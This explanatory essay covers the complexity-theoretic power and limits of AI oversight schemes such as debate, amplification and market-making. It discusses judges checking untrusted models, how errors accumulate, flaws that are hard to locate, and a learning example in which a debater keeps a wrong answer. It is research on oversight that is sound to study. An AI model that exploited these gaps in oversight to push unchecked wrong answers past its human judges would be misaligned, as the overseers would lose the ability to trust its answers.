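Leike and colleagues used an analogy to show that recursive reward modelling can solve problems in NP. In July 2020 Hubinger extended this to PSPACE, then to EXP in a follow-up later that month.

| Scheme | First post | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification, recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market-making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
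| Amplification or market-making with pointers | All decidable problems | All decidable problems |

NEXP is like NP, except that the solution can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A problem is decidable if some program always gives the right answer eventually, with no limit on time or memory. Pointers are references to stored texts, and H can follow a pointer without reading the whole text it refers to.

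All the new proofs have H check one step of a computation and rely on the model's answer for the rest. Take a simple machine that determines whether a row of digits contains an even number of ones. It starts in the state "even" and reads the digits from left to right, changing between "even" and "odd" at each one. It answers yes if it ends in the state "even". For the row 1011, it goes through these steps:

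| Question for M: what will the machine answer from here? | Step that H checks | Next situation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 1011 left | Reads 1, changes state | Odd, 011 left | No |
| Odd, 011 left | Reads 0, keeps state | Odd, 11 left | No |
| Odd, 11 left | Reads 1, changes state | Even, 1 left | No |
| Even, 1 left | Reads 1, changes state | Odd, nothing left | No |
| Odd, nothing left | Stops | – | No |

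H can answer the last question without M's help. For any earlier question, H works out the next situation, asks M what the machine will answer from there, and gives the same answer. In amplification, M learns to give the answers H gives, so an optimal M must be right about the last question, then about the one before it, and so on back to the first.

In recursive reward modelling, H works out an answer in the same way and rewards the agent for matching it, so an optimal agent gives the same answers as in amplification. This proof does not use the assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, because H produces an answer, with help, before judging the agent's. We therefore learn little from it about tasks like judging a novel, where H has no model answer to compare with.

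The proof for market-making works like Hubinger's solution to the summing problem. H listens only to arguments of a fixed form. One such argument is that the answer for "even, 1011 left" is no because one step leads to "odd, 011 left", for which M predicts no. H can check the step, and M's predictions are stable only when they are all correct.

This version can solve only problems in PSPACE because H has to read and copy the machine's entire memory. A computation in EXP may fill far more memory than H can read, so Hubinger has H ask about one memory cell at a time. For example, H might ask which symbol is three cells to the left of the machine's position after step 5,000. The answer depends on only a few facts about step 4,999, which H can get from M. The questions stay short because even the step number 10^30 takes only 31 digits to write.

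In the market-making proof, Adv also tells H at which step the machine stops. In the follow-up, H instead calculates an upper limit on the number of steps and asks about the step at that limit, since a machine that has stopped no longer changes. The proof then doesn't require an adversary, so it also works for amplification and recursive reward modelling.

Recursive reward modelling and market-making therefore rank equally, at least without pointers. The table is not a reliable ranking, because most of its entries are only lower bounds. Debate ranks below the others largely because its judge cannot ask the debaters further questions. Cross-examination allows such questions and raises debate to NEXP.

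### Optimal models and ideal judges

Optimal versions of these models would answer questions that no real computer can answer in a reasonable time. A commenter on Hubinger's post concluded that the usual arguments for such schemes do not show that any real model is safe, because those arguments are about optimal models, which nobody can build. The commenter had to assume that PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved, but the results for EXP make that assumption unnecessary.

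Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models may not carry over to real ones, but did not think this was necessarily bad news. He took it to mean that researchers also needed guarantees for suboptimal models. In a draft for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah compared the theorems to a proof that a learning algorithm works under ideal conditions. He would trust a practical algorithm more if it were based on one with such a proof.

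That seems a fair account of their value, but mistakes accumulate over long chains of steps. Even if M has only a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake at each step, independent of the others, a chain of a million steps is free of mistakes only about 37% of the time, and computations in EXP can be far longer.

H also cannot tell whether M is at optimum, and has to trust answers that H cannot check. The steps of a computation have a fixed order, so wrong answers cannot support each other in a circle, but Shah's objection still applies to questions without such an order. According to Hubinger, debate reaches NP instead of PSPACE if one counts only problems whose answers a person can verify in polynomial time.

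Real people are not polynomial-time machines either. Another commenter pointed out that a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have a fixed amount of time and patience. H must also ignore every argument that lacks the required form, however persuasive, which a program can do easily but a person may not.

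Later work on debate has replaced some of these assumptions. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024) discuss a version in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing power than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements can stay the same however long the computation is. This answers part of the objection about optimal models, since the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect, which the original classes leave out.

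The UK's AI Security Institute considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way. In one recent version, the proof that a model can play its part relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and the institute suspects this is unavoidable. The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* also lists systematic human error as a major problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires, in addition to debate, guarantees that training explores enough strategies, a solution to arguments whose flaws are too hard to locate, and good human input.

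### Judgements that nobody can write as a formula

Some of the strongest results in complexity theory may not apply to human judges. For example, a single untrusted AI can in theory convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof relies on turning the question into arithmetic. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0, so "x and y" becomes x × y. The checker then tests the AI's claims at random values, such as x = 5, where a false claim will very probably fail.

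In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, first author on the original debate proposal, argued that this does not work when part of the question is a human judgement. A person can say whether a letter is polite with a certain sentence (x = 1) or without it (x = 0), but x = 5 has no meaning. Irving suggested that proofs about oversight should relativise, meaning they should still hold when everyone can consult an oracle, a black box whose workings they cannot see. Here the oracle stands for human judgement.

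Debate still reaches PSPACE under this condition. One debater makes the "there is" moves, the other makes the "for every" moves, and the judge can consult the oracle when checking the result. A single AI generally does not reach PSPACE. In *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that researchers constructed an oracle for which one AI cannot even prove everything that a quantum computer could work out quickly.

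Hubinger's step-by-step proofs seem to pass the test too. If a step of the computation consults the oracle, H can ask the oracle the same question, as long as the question is short enough for H to read. The result for all decidable problems is more doubtful. Irving expected it to fail once the theory included practical obstacles, and pointed out that no computer has the unlimited memory that pointers require.

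Irving thinks passing the test is not enough, because a single oracle does not represent the limits of the AI's own intuition. A second AI is not always necessary, either. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives proofs for a single AI that relativise if a few wrong answers from the oracle would not change the result. This could suit a question that depends on many small human judgements, but not one where a single judgement decides the answer.

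### Finding the right strategy

Lechner and colleagues, who criticised theorists for neglecting how debaters learn, argue that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. They think an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from what it has learned about the world. No physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems efficiently. A system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins tend to be like.

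In one example, debaters can play well by one standard and still learn nothing. Every round uses the same yes-or-no question. The first debater chooses an answer and either a strong or a weak argument. If the debater uses the strong argument, the judge announces the true answer, whatever the opponent replies. If the debater uses the weak argument, the judge announces whichever answer the opponent supports.

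Suppose the opponent wants to minimize its worst-case losses. In that case, it faces the strong argument every time and always loses, so every strategy is equally good by this standard, including always agreeing. A quarter of the time, the first debater begins with the wrong answer and the weak argument. An opponent that always agrees then lets it win every round, so it never changes its answer.

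If the opponent instead counts only the losses it could have avoided, its best strategy is always to disagree. The first debater then loses unless it gives the right answer with the strong argument, and it gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average before finding that combination. An opponent trained by trial and error would have an incentive to disagree, because it could win rounds that way. The opponent's agreement is therefore partly a result of using the worst-case standard.

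Hubinger's step-by-step proofs also leave out learning. They show which answers an optimal M would give, but not how many examples M would need to learn them. For a computation of 10^30 steps, training could cover only a tiny fraction of the questions that the final answer depends on, and M would have to generalise correctly to the rest.

### What changed in October 2026

Mathematicians have not settled whether P equals NP, but in October 2026 AI systems refuted a stronger claim about how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. The claim concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A typical condition is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, but there are 2^n possible solutions.

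The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that an algorithm from OpenAI refutes this hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation.

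Aaronson (2026) puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly exp(n/√log n). As a fraction of n, the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. With constants ignored and the logarithm taken to base two, it falls to a tenth of n only when n reaches 2^100.

The result also applies beyond 3-SAT. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that if a standard model of a computer can check a problem's solutions in T steps, a computer can determine whether a solution exists in 2^(cT) steps, where the fraction c shrinks as T grows. For very large problems of this kind, the gap between checking and finding a solution is therefore narrower than most researchers had assumed.

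The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, while checking a 3-SAT solution takes one pass. The hypothesis implied that P and NP are different, but they can be different even though the hypothesis is false. Hubinger's proofs do not rely on it, so they are unaffected.

Nothing changes for puzzles of a practical size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method practical programs already use.

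The refutation weakens one common reason for believing that P and NP are different, which is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) notes that the same reason supported conjectures about two other problems, which have now been refuted as well. But there is another reason to believe that P and NP are different, because a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which many researchers find implausible. The other two conjectures had no comparable support.

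The refutation was itself easier to check than to find. Researchers had not found such an algorithm in 27 years, but within days of OpenAI's announcement two of them had posted simpler proofs. Lean had also verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

Neither the refutation nor an answer to P versus NP would settle whether most work that people want to oversee is easier to check than to do. If P and NP are different, some problems are hard to solve and easy to check, but a ten-year company strategy may still be hard to judge. If they are equal, the fastest algorithm could be too slow to use, and people would still find many solutions easier to check than to discover.
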